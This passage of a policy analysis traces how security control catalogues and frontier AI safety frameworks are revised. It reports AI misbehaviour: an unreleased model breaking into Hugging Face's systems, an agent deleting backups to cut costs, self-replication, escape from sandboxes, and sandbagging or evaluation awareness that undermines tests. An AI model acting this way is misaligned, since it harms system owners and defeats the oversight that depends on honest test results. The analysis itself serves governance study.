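| Forged identity tokens | SC-12, management of cryptographic keys | Microsoft email breach, 2023 | IA-13, November 2023 |
| Faulty software updates | SI-2, which includes testing updates | CrowdStrike, July 2024 | SI-2(7), August 2025 |

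All three hazards had a general control years before the incident, and all three incidents happened anyway.

In the SolarWinds attack, intruders hid malicious code in updates to network management software, and about 18,000 customers, including several federal agencies, installed them. NIST published its supply chain family less than three months before anyone discovered the attack, and by then customers had been installing the updates since the spring. SA-12 was much older, but only the high baseline included it, and it let each organisation choose its own safeguards. Many organisations would have checked updates for the supplier's digital signature, which these updates carried.

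The forged tokens had less to do with a missing control, because SC-12 was in every baseline and required organisations to manage their keys, including how they store and destroy them. Microsoft had stopped replacing its consumer signing keys in 2021, and the stolen one dated from 2016. Pillitteri still called the lack of specific guidance a gap in the catalogue. In 2017 the security company CyberArk had described how to forge tokens with a stolen key, and the SolarWinds intruders used the technique in 2020. IA-13 appeared six years after CyberArk's description and four months after Microsoft disclosed the breach.

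CrowdStrike is the most interesting of the three because customers could no longer always follow the general control, SI-2, which tells organisations to test updates for side effects before installing them. CrowdStrike sent a certain kind of update to its security software straight to customers' machines, so customers couldn't test it first. A faulty one crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. NIST doesn't mention CrowdStrike in its account of Release 5.2.0 and cites only the executive order. The new enhancement, SI-2(7), requires organisations to find the cause of a failed update and act on it, so it helps only after an update has failed.

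These cases make general controls look weaker than they probably are. SolarWinds became famous because the safeguards failed. If least privilege stopped a similar attack at some agency in 2019, it made no news and left no trace in the revision history. The dates show when NIST published a control, not how well it worked. To find that out, someone has to examine the control on a real system, and NIST presents its assessment procedures as the way to do so.

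The selection also leaves out hazards that nobody has noticed, because they have no incident or control to list. The table therefore can't show how many of these hazards a catalogue fails to cover.

### How OWASP looks for what its data miss

OWASP has tried to deal with part of that problem in its Top 10, a list of the leading security risks for web applications. The Top 10 explains in some detail how OWASP decides what to include, which few other catalogues do.

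OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) draws on test results for more than 2.8 million applications, supplied by security companies and other contributors. OWASP sorted the results by type of weakness, using a public dictionary that MITRE keeps, and found 589 types. For each type, it calculated the share of applications with at least one instance. An application with 4,000 instances counted the same as one with four, because automated tools report every repetition while human testers tend to report a problem once. OWASP then grouped the weaknesses, brought in scores for how easily attackers could exploit them and how much damage would follow, and ranked twelve categories.

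OWASP used test data to fill only eight of the ten places. It let a survey of 221 security practitioners promote two more categories because it considers test data backward-looking. Someone has to discover a new weakness, work out how to test for it, build the test into a tool and run the tool on many applications before the weakness shows up in the figures, which may take years.

Software supply chain failures had the fewest occurrences of any category in the data, but the highest average scores for exploitability and impact. Practitioners named them their top concern, and they ranked third in the final list.

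The survey influenced at least two other entries. OWASP credits it with keeping logging and alerting failures on the list. In longform.social's *Software supply chain risks join the OWASP top 10 list*, Brian Glas, a project leader, says it also moved the mishandling of errors and other exceptional conditions into the top ten after several years just outside it.

In 2017 practitioners voted to include poor logging and insecure deserialisation, in which a program rebuilds an object from data that an attacker has altered. Security Magazine reported that the 2021 edition again took eight categories from data and two from a survey. The two survey categories were logging, which was chosen again, and server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send requests on the attacker's behalf.

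OWASP merged deserialisation into a wider category in 2021 and did the same with server-side request forgery in 2025. Logging has needed votes to be included in three consecutive editions. None of these three picks has later qualified for its own category based on the data.

That seemingly poor record is weak evidence about whether the practitioners were right. The two merged weaknesses are still on the list inside other categories. OWASP expects the data always to underrepresent logging, since a tester outside an application can't easily see whether anyone reads its logs. If the survey exists to catch what testing misses, later test data can't show whether it succeeded, and breach investigations would be a better check.

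The survey can also lag behind attacks. In 2019, an intruder used server-side request forgery to take the details of about 100 million people from Capital One, a US bank. Practitioners promoted that category two years later, before the test data would have justified it.

### The case for waiting three or four years

OWASP has chosen not to publish its list more often. In *OWASP updates Top 10 list, supply chain risks now top concern* (Hipolito, 2025), Glas says that a gap of three to four years provides stability and gives the industry time to work on the risks already listed. He adds that each organisation should keep its own list and update it more often. Dave Wichers, then an OWASP board member, made a similar case in 2013. Stealthbits quotes him as doubting that the top risks change substantially every year and pointing out how much work each edition takes.

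The argument for infrequent revision is fairly strong for web applications. Broken access control was on OWASP's first list in 2003 and now ranks first, so an annual edition would mostly have repeated the previous one. Other organisations can also be slow to use a new edition. Version 1.1 of PCI DSS still referred to OWASP's 2004 list when the 2007 list was available.

The argument is weaker for AI-generated code. Few programmers used AI tools when OWASP published its 2021 list, but a great many did by the next edition in 2025. Tanya Janca, a lead author, says the team had no data showing that such code is significantly riskier than code written by people. Feedback from practitioners persuaded the team to include it anyway, as "Inappropriate Trust in AI Generated Code", in a short section on issues that nearly made the top ten. If OWASP keeps to its usual interval, the category can't enter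 the main list before 2028.

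## Revision histories of AI control lists

OWASP keeps separate lists of risks for language models and for agents, so it doesn't have to wait until 2028 to warn people about AI. Other bodies also publish AI-only lists, and they revise them at very different rates. NIST hasn't revised its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) since publishing it in January 2023, while MITRE moved ATLAS to monthly updates in 2026.

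| List | Publisher | Interval | Example of a change | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI RMF | NIST | No revision since January 2023 | Revision in progress | A White House plan |
| Cyber AI Profile | NIST | No final version yet | Preliminary draft, December 2025 | Discussions with security specialists |
| SP 800-53 overlays for AI | NIST | No draft overlay by October 2026 | Outline of the first overlay, January 2026 | Feedback at a workshop |
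| Framework for bank examiners | Office of the Comptroller of the Currency | New in 2026 | 16 components | Banks' use of generative AI and agents |
| Top 10 for language models | OWASP | 15 months between the first two full editions | Two new entries, November 2024 | New ways of building with language models |
| ATT&CK | MITRE | About six months | Techniques that use or target AI, October 2026 | Observed attacks |
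| ATLAS | MITRE | One month | 15 techniques, September 2025 | New agent products |
| AIUC-1 | Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company | Three months | 26 requirements changed, early 2026 | A quarterly schedule |

None of these lists has the force of law. AIUC-1 comes closest to being binding, because a company must meet it to get a certificate. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the US, wrote its framework for its own examiners, who may use it when they inspect a bank. The other lists are voluntary.

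### NIST's AI framework and its profiles

According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, the framework took 18 months to write and more than 240 organisations contributed. NIST held the workshop on the second draft in October 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT six weeks later. By the time the finished framework came out in January 2023, millions of people were already using a kind of AI that probably few of the contributors had been thinking of.

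NIST dealt with generative AI in a profile, a companion document that applies its AI Risk Management Framework to one technology or sector. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 gave NIST 270 days to write the profile. NIST published it on the last day, 26 July 2024, which was 20 months after the release of ChatGPT.

The current revision of NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) has little to do with new AI capabilities. *AI RMF 1.0* mentions only one specific reason for the revision, the White House AI Action Plan of July 2025, which told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. The plan set no deadline. NIST may be making other changes too, since removing references to three topics shouldn't take more than a year.

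NIST seems to meet deadlines that the White House sets but miss those it sets itself. It published the generative AI profile on the day it was due and SP 800-53 Release 5.2.0 six days early. But it has missed its own targets for the overlays and abandoned its two-year schedule for reviewing SP 800-53. These are only four cases, though the pattern would make sense for an agency with too few staff for its workload.

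The Cyber AI Profile is also unfinished. It applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general set of security outcomes, to protecting AI systems, defending against attacks that use AI, and using AI for defence. NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is a preliminary draft from December 2025, and NIST plans another public draft before the final text. NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* lists three online working sessions in April and May 2026 and gives the current status as "Reviewing Comments".

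### No overlay for agents yet

The overlays matter more for this subject than either profile because they would attach AI guidance to controls that assessors already check. NIST proposed them in August 2025 after requests at a workshop, according to its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*.

NIST first aimed to issue a draft overlay early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January 2026 it issued an annotated outline instead and rescheduled the first drafts for April to June. On 20 October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* still listed no draft overlays, including for agents. The newest item on the page was a notice that NIST had renamed the project to match the government's new term for AI.

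NIST (2026) proposes an introductory volume and four overlays, the last of which covers agents, and intends to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. The first overlay covers predictive AI, and its two examples are a system that forecasts when machines will need repair and one that screens job applicants. Companies were using both kinds of system long before ChatGPT. Starting with familiar technology lets NIST test its method, but it also means that the organisations whose systems are changing fastest have to wait longest for an overlay they can use.

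The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published its AI Controls Matrix in July 2025, a month before NIST's concept paper. The matrix has 243 control objectives and builds on the association's older catalogue for cloud services.

A summary table in NIST's outline shows how the agency might adapt 11 existing controls and enhancements to predictive AI. NIST would add explanation to all 11, recommend a parameter for one, and change the requirement in none. For AC-6, the least privilege control, it would add that organisations should work out the minimum access for "users, services, models, and pipelines". NIST therefore seems to think the existing wording of SP 800-53 mostly works for predictive AI. Agents may need more, since the moderate baseline that the overlays assume doesn't include monitoring accounts for atypical use.

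The method worries me less for its speed than for what it leaves out.

For each attack in its taxonomy of attacks on AI, NIST identifies the SP 800-53 controls that would counter it, marks those already in the moderate baseline, and tailors the result to the use case. This process leaves out hazards that don't involve an attacker. If an agent deletes a customer database because it misjudged its task, AC-6 (least privilege) might still limit the damage, but only because NIST had selected that control to counter attackers.

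On 9 November 2026, NIST issued a draft edition of the taxonomy that focuses on attacks on agents, with comments open until 18 December (NIST, 2026). This should help the agent overlay address attacks. But *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) still arranges the material by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, so the overlay could arrive sooner and still have the same gap.

### ATLAS and ATT&CK

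MITRE updated ATLAS in 18 different months between June 2021 and October 2025, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). The gaps between updates averaged three months but ranged from one to seven. A technique reported at a random time would have waited about two months for the next update, which is more than half the average gap because more reports fall in the long gaps. With monthly updates, the wait would be about two weeks.

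The updates have also been large. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that a project with 16 companies, including Microsoft and JPMorganChase, helped develop, update and expand ATLAS with more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than 20 case studies and more than 10 mitigations.

Since September 2025, MITRE has graded each technique by the evidence for it. A "feasible" technique has worked in research, a "demonstrated" one has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and a "realized" one has been used by an attacker in a real incident. This makes recognition, the second stage between a capability and a control, much easier. MITRE can list a technique based on a laboratory result and change the grade later, and a company with little time can filter out techniques that attackers haven't used yet.

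However, the "Realized" grade requires a "threat actor" and an incident that targets an AI-enabled system. If an agent broke into another company's ordinary web server on its own initiative, the break-in would meet neither condition.

MITRE's response to OpenClaw shows how quickly this kind of list can be updated. OpenClaw, a free agent that people run on their own computers and connect to their email, files and chat accounts, became very popular in January 2026. *MITRE ATLAS*, a page on an unofficial AI security wiki, dates MITRE's investigation to 9 February and credits it with seven new techniques, with the caveat that the wiki's technique counts come mainly from a security vendor. MITRE's OpenClaw report was apparently the first of the rapid response reports that Cunningham and Dotter describe. A case study covers OpenClaw control panels that users had left exposed.

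The wiki also lists two techniques that MITRE added the same month: publishing a poisoned tool for agents to install, and "Escape to Host", which is breaking out of an isolated environment through an agent's tools. A model trying to copy itself to another computer might need to escape this way, so ATLAS covers part of autonomous replication, but as something an attacker does.

ATT&CK changes more slowly and has a stricter standard of evidence, since MITRE (2026) describes it as "grounded in real-world observations". An organisation that relies on ATT&CK alone will therefore learn of a new kind of attack only after somebody has suffered it. MITRE released version 19 on 28 April 2026 and version 20 on 13 October. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), version 20 added techniques that use or target AI and a record of an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems.

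Version 20 also added techniques for ordinary office and cloud computers without adding any mitigations for them. That part of ATT&CK has 706 techniques and sub-techniques but only 44 mitigations, or one for every 16. ATLAS had one for every four in September 2025. These ratios are crude, because a technique can have several mitigations or none, but they suggest that the list of attacks can grow quickly while the list of defences stays short, as Ashby's tortoise example would predict. ATLAS may have had fewer techniques per mitigation because defences for AI are more specialised, or just because ATLAS is younger.

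### AIUC-1 and certificates that date

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) is a start-up that insures AI agents and publishes AIUC-1, a standard that companies can have their agents certified against. An insurer has reason to keep such a standard current, because it pays if a certified agent causes damage. It also has reason to keep the certificate attainable, since companies that fail won't buy the insurance.

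*AIUC-1*, another page on the wiki, reports that the update for the first quarter of 2026 modified 26 requirements, roughly half of the standard's 50 or so. By comparison, SP 800-53 Release 5.2.0 added or revised four entries out of more than 1,000. Some of AIUC's changes may have been small, because the same update labelled the kind of evidence each requirement needs, such as legal or technical.

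That update also introduced a questionnaire about an agent's capabilities, apparently to determine which requirements apply to it. This is a sensible way to handle change. If an email agent gains the ability to make phone calls, the company can answer the questionnaire again to see which voice requirements now apply. AIUC doesn't need to write anything new as long as its requirements already cover voice.

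Frequent revision makes the certificate harder to interpret. Suppose a company gets a one-year certificate in January. By December AIUC will have updated the standard three times, and a customer comparing the company with a rival certified in October will be comparing results from different tests. Under the wiki's rule, a company counts as certified only if it meets the most recent quarterly version. That keeps the certificate meaningful, but a company may have to recheck half its requirements in a quarter with many revisions.

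On 19 October 2026 the AICPA, the US professional body for accountants, launched a joint certification with AIUC, as Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*. It combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, a widely used type of report on a service company's controls, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). A SOC 2 report often covers six or twelve months, during which AIUC-1 can change two to four times, so the accountant and the client will have to agree on which version to use. AIUC has told the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, that conclusions about an AI system need "appropriate refresh".

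### Products and uninstructed actions

Most of these changes follow developments in AI products. The 15 techniques that MITRE added to ATLAS in September 2025 all describe attacks on an agent or through one. Six concern the agent's configuration, three concern poisoning its memory or conversations, and the rest involve its tools, its stored documents and instructions hidden in what it reads. MITRE developed the techniques with Zenity, a company that sells security for agents. AIUC's theme for the second quarter of 2026 was similar, covering agent permissions, outside suppliers and the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools.

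Entries based on a specific product can become outdated when that product is retired. In 2023, both OWASP and MITRE had an entry about plugins, the add-ons that let ChatGPT use other services. OpenAI retired plugins in April 2024. OWASP dropped its entry that November, and MITRE renamed "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation" in September 2025. The risk that a model with access to tools could misuse them remained the same.

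OWASP's 2023 list also had a more general entry, "Excessive Agency", which covers any damaging action by a model with too much access, whether the cause is an attacker, a badly worded request or the model's own plan. OWASP kept the entry in its second edition and expanded it as agents became more common.

OWASP's list for agents, from December 2025, goes further with an entry called "Rogue Agents". The entry covers agents that depart from their intended purpose, and focuses on what they do afterwards rather than on what caused the departure. In one example, an agent told to reduce cloud costs learns that deleting backups is the most effective way to do it. The list also names autonomous replication, in an example where an agent makes unauthorised copies of itself across a network, though somebody has compromised that agent first.

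*NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, also on the wiki, says that the AI RMF has nothing on rogue agents. That seems too harsh, because the 2023 framework asks organisations to have ways of switching off AI systems whose results are inconsistent with their intended use, and a rogue agent fits that description fairly well. But the framework doesn't specify how quickly the switch must work or who should test it.

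In its framework, the OCC (2026) tells examiners that a bank's controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of an agent's failure or misuse increase. The risk rating depends on those consequences, the agent's authority and the degree of human oversight, rather than on how advanced the technology is. A simple program that can start payments may therefore receive a higher risk rating than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

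This approach needs no list of abilities, and it covers "unauthorized, inappropriate, or unsafe actions" whether or not anyone told the agent to take them. But it relies on the bank's limits holding. If the drafting model could find a flaw in the bank's software and reach the payment system, its low rating would be wrong, and the examiner would have had no reason to check. The OCC expects to update the framework regularly, which may help if examiners hear about such cases.

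Federal guidance began to address uninstructed behaviour directly in October 2026, when NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defined a type of incident by an agent's "uninstructed" actions. Evaluation awareness is harder to fit into any of these lists. The OCC's framework calls for evidence that controls keep working and lists testing as one source, but a model that recognises a test could make that evidence misleading without taking any unauthorised action.

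### What faster revision gains

Moving ATLAS to monthly updates means the average new technique is published about six weeks sooner. A security team that acts on updates the same week gets the full benefit, which could matter a great deal during something like the OpenClaw episode. An organisation that acts only when an auditor asks gains almost nothing, because auditors don't certify anyone against ATLAS. The wait for a new technique to enter a binding requirement can be open-ended, as it is for IA-13, the identity provider control.

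OWASP's list for language models was the first to warn about agents, even though it is revised less often than ATLAS or AIUC-1. OWASP published "Excessive Agency" in August 2023, two years before MITRE's large batch of agent techniques and more than three years before NIST's draft taxonomy of attacks on agents. OWASP was early because it described the problem broadly, at a time when few companies had agents.

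## Safety frameworks and laws that list dangerous capabilities

AI developers also list dangerous abilities in their frontier safety frameworks, usually before any model has them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) counted at least 12 companies with such a framework in November 2025, more than double the number at the start of that year.

### How a threshold works

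OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it can, for example, carry out a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target by itself. OpenAI must then have safeguards against misuse before releasing the model, and safeguards against the model acting on its own before using it widely inside the company. A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI must then halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

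OpenAI runs automated tests before release to find out whether a model has crossed a threshold. It decides in advance which scores would be a warning sign. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results. It can ask for slower checks, such as laboratory studies, and then recommends what to do. Company leaders make the decision, and a board committee oversees it.

OpenAI's safety framework is still a list, though of abilities instead of controls. OpenAI tracks an ability only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible route to harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the ability. The harm must kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars, be impossible with older tools, and be either immediate or irreversible. The measurement criterion makes it harder to prepare for new abilities in advance. If nobody knows how to test for an ability yet,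 it stays off the tracked list and no threshold can trigger safeguards against it, even if OpenAI is very worried about it.

### Replication leaves the lists

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind covered autonomous replication in their first frameworks. Between October 2024 and April 2025, all three stopped treating it as a threshold.

| | Autonomous replication | Deception in tests | AI research ability |
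|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Trigger for safeguards in 2023, only a checkpoint from October 2024, no threshold of its own in 2026 | Part of a wider misalignment threshold in 2026 | Threshold since October 2024, revised in 2025 and 2026 |
| OpenAI | Part of "Model Autonomy" until April 2025, then a Research Category | Research Category since April 2025 | Tracked separately since April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Threshold in 2024, dropped in February 2025 | Covered through "instrumental reasoning" since February 2025 | Threshold since 2024 |

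Anthropic's 2023 policy treated early signs of self-replication as a reason for stronger safeguards. In the next version, signs of autonomy only prompted further evaluation. Google DeepMind's first threshold described a model that could acquire resources and run copies of itself on rented hardware. Google DeepMind replaced it with a threshold for instrumental reasoning, which concerns whether a model is stealthy enough and understands its situation well enough to get around human oversight.

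OpenAI's April 2025 framework split Model Autonomy into three parts and tracked only AI self-improvement. OpenAI left out the other two because their threat models, the accounts of how they would lead to harm, were "not yet sufficiently mature". Autonomous replication became a Research Category, which OpenAI studies without setting a threshold. OpenAI plans to respond to replication by converting it to a Tracked Category, so it would have to add the hazard to its main list before it could decide which safeguards the hazard requires.

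The change is less drastic than it looks, because OpenAI defines the category as replication that doesn't use any tracked ability. A model that hacks its way onto other people's servers would count under cybersecurity. The category covers only models that survive by other means, perhaps by earning money and renting servers.

OpenAI also made sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in a test than in real use, a Research Category. The planned response here is more concrete, as OpenAI would either find a test that overcomes the sandbagging or assume the model is as capable as a cautious upper estimate suggests. This addresses the weakness that evaluation awareness creates in an assessment, but only if someone detects the sandbagging first. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, calls the new version "clearly better but underspecified", especially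 on misaligned models.

OpenAI, by contrast, promoted AI research ability because faster research could produce new abilities and risks more quickly than the company could notice them. A company that tracks research ability may therefore get some warning of hazards that aren't on its list, although it wouldn't know which ones to expect.

### Critical before the rewrite

In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level, but it did not do so. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company determined on 7 August 2026 that an unreleased model called Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on 1 September.

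OpenAI had therefore described the ability at least 16 months before one of its models had it, but had not specified the safeguards it would require. The space for safeguards next to the Critical threshold contained only an instruction to halt development until OpenAI had specified some, plus a few words on public policy for the biological category.

OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune (2026) reports that this was the first time the company had paused any development over safety concerns. OpenAI also required stronger isolation for code that models write and monitoring of all use of Astra with tools. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the activity it covers. Some work on Astra continued under the strictest security rules. Outsiders can't easily judge whether this kept the promise to halt, because the framework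 never defined a Critical standard for safeguards.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that another unreleased OpenAI model had meanwhile broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI says Astra, the first model it rated Critical, played no part in the break-in, so the model responsible can't have had that rating. Even for a model rated High, OpenAI requires only security controls during development, and safeguards against misuse and misalignment only before release or wide internal use. OpenAI's list included cybersecurity, but most of the matching safeguards applied too late to cover a model that caused harm during testing.

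OpenAI said on 18 August that it needed to go beyond its current framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the company considers the original framework, largely written in December 2023, obsolete for models that can hack autonomously. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, describes a framework for the new practices as still in progress, and no finished replacement seems to have appeared by early December. OpenAI changed the safeguards themselves within weeks, so its practices lag much less than its written framework does. However, outsiders can hold the company only to the written framework.

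### Anthropic separates plans from recommendations

Anthropic has revised its policy far more often. It published nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in the last four and a half months of that period. Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. The largest change came in February 2026 with version 3.0, when Anthropic began separating what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace.

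The two columns can differ greatly. Under the industry column, security for a model that can automate AI research should be able to stop very well-resourced attackers from stealing the model. In its own column, Anthropic promises ambitious security research projects but does not promise that they will succeed.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concludes that honesty about such limits is better than commitments a company won't follow, but raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Some of Anthropic's new goals do have deadlines. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met one, to get better at finding ways around its own safeguards, almost three months before its deadline of 1 January 2027.

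Anthropic has also changed its threshold for AI research. In 2024, the threshold was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Version 3.4 requires either a model that can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or a doubling in the speed of AI progress for reasons that plausibly include automation.

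Doubling the speed of progress takes far more than doubling a year's gain. If developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their methods three times as efficient, the yearly gain is ninefold. At double speed, they would make two years of progress in one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Anthropic can act on an expected doubling, but to confirm one it must compare the new rate with the trend over at least three generations of models. The policy suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists this threshold and the one for novel biological and chemical weapons among the policy's recent changes.

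In the section on misaligned models, Anthropic says it can't guarantee that it will keep meeting its own recommendation, partly because models may become better at detecting tests (evaluation awareness) and manipulating them.

### Scoring twelve frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared the frameworks of twelve companies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company on 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it didn't mention, 10% if it only acknowledged it, and 25% if it partly addressed it. One researcher first scored three of the groups and another scored governance. Two more then checked all 780 scores.

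Anthropic scored highest with 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, and Google DeepMind scored 20%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%, so most could improve a lot by copying their competitors.

The most important result for anticipation is that all twelve companies scored 10% or less on commitments to look for risks that nobody has identified yet. Amazon and G42 hinted that red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) might reveal new risks, and Nvidia said it may test for "emerging risks". The other nine apparently scored zero. OWASP surveys practitioners to find what is missing from its data, but most AI companies don't promise any equivalent.

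For loss of control, the companies typically described open research questions instead of mitigations. All scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and many used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development.

These scores measure what companies wrote, which may be better or worse than what they do. For example, Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming in 2022, but Stelling and colleagues gave the company no credit for it because it wasn't in the company's framework. A company could also score well with thresholds that were far too high, since the study looked for commitments without judging their quality.

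Scores also depend on the choice of criteria. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, which also considers other evidence, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, whose staff helped write the framework of G42, the company in third place. They took their benchmark from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote their study.

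The study covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. Version 3.0 might gain points for its new risk reports and lose points for its weaker commitments, so the 34% score is weak evidence of where Anthropic stands now.

### How the law builds in revision

Governments have started to use these frameworks in law, and each has its own way of updating the requirements.

| Source | What can change | Who changes it | Use by early December 2026 |
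|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Which models have extra duties | European Commission, by delegated act | Apparently none |
| EU code of practice | Listed risks and measures | The EU's AI Office, in a review expected at least every two years | First review due by mid-2027 |
| California's SB 53 | Each company's framework | The company, at least once a year | First yearly reviews due around January 2027 |
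| California's SB 53 | Legal definitions | A state department recommends, the legislature decides | First recommendations due by 1 January 2027 |
| White House Accord | Minimum standards | The companies that signed it | First standards due by 31 January 2027 |

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", and presumes such risk in any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. The Commission can change that figure by delegated act, a kind of secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a few months. This is much quicker than amending the Act, but it only changes which models the duties cover and doesn't add a hazard.

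The European code of practice, published in July 2025, is a document companies can sign to show that they comply. It specifies four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Companies must also look for other risks, and the abilities they should consider include self-replication and knowing when someone is evaluating the model. Both of these test cases were therefore on a European list a few months after OpenAI decided not to track them.

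SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework, review it every year, and explain material changes within 30 days. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. A developer can reduce its risk of a fine by promising less, although its framework must still cover the subjects the law requires.

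OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in May 2026 to meet both sets of rules, shows that a legal list can bring back a risk a company had dropped. OpenAI removed persuasion from its own framework in April 2025 because the harm didn't fit its definition of severe. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would instead handle the risk through its terms of service and by monitoring how people used its models. The 2026 framework covers persuasion again as harmful manipulation, one of the four risks in the EU code. It also lowers the threshold for severe harm from thousands of deaths or serious injuries to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident.

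The governance framework also restores parts of both test cases in its three tiers for loss of control. A model in the lowest tier can recognise an evaluation if prompted, while one in the highest can acquire resources and expand its capacity as people try to stop it. OpenAI calls most of these tiers "exploratory" and sets out none for harmful manipulation. Although the law could make OpenAI address the hazards, it couldn't supply the missing tests.

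The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a voluntary agreement that six companies signed on 29 September 2026. They agreed to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. But the accord says companies should ensure their models don't hack or access systems in unintended ways. This resembles an outcome statement and applies whether or not a model has crossed a capability threshold. How much it adds will depend on the minimum standards due in January.

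### Do companies move thresholds as they approach them?

Critics say that companies loosen their thresholds when a model is about to cross them. The clearest case is xAI. Its draft framework had specific thresholds, but the final version, released in August 2025, didn't. xAI had released Grok 4 the month before, and according to Stelling and colleagues, the model exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds.

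Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, another awkward case, took effect on 14 May 2025. It narrowed the range of insiders that the company's next security level had to stop from stealing a model. Eight days later, Anthropic activated that level for Claude Opus 4.

Competition also gives companies a reason to loosen their rules. OpenAI may reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards. It would have to announce the change, judge that overall risk didn't meaningfully increase, and keep its protections stronger than the rival's. Several other companies also measure risk relative to competitors, so a series of adjustments that are each reasonable could weaken standards everywhere.

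Companies reply that early thresholds were guesses and should change as people learn more, and they are largely right. Nobody in 2023 had tested a model that could do much AI research, and "the work of an entry-level researcher" proved hard to define. A model might write code better than a junior researcher and still be unable to do the whole job. Companies also don't always weaken their rules when their models approach a threshold. OpenAI's new requirements in August 2026 were stricter and expensive.

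If a threshold was a poor guess, the company should change it before a model gets close to it. Once a model is close, the company knows what it would have to do or give up under the old threshold, and it writes the rule it has to follow. NIST has much less to gain from making a control easier to meet.

Publishing the changes helps outsiders to some extent. Anthropic provides a marked-up copy of each recent revision, so anyone can see which words changed, but not what the company knew about its newest model at the time. If companies published their latest test results with each change, outsiders could tell much more easily whether a company had moved a threshold because the threshold was wrong or because a model was about to cross it.

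## Coverage studies: how much AI risk existing controls reach

Researchers use coverage studies to estimate how many hazards a control catalogue misses, which its revision history doesn't show. They take a list of hazards, have people or software judge which of the catalogue's controls address each one, and count the hazards that no control addresses.

The count depends on what "address" means. In the earlier example, an AI agent deletes a customer database because it misjudged its task. Least privilege could prevent this, unless the agent needs permission to delete records. Backups would let the company recover, logs would show what happened, and a training course might have taught staff to give clearer instructions. A generous judge would count all four controls as addressing the hazard, while a strict judge who counts only controls that reliably stop the deletion may find none.

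### SP 800-53 against known attacks

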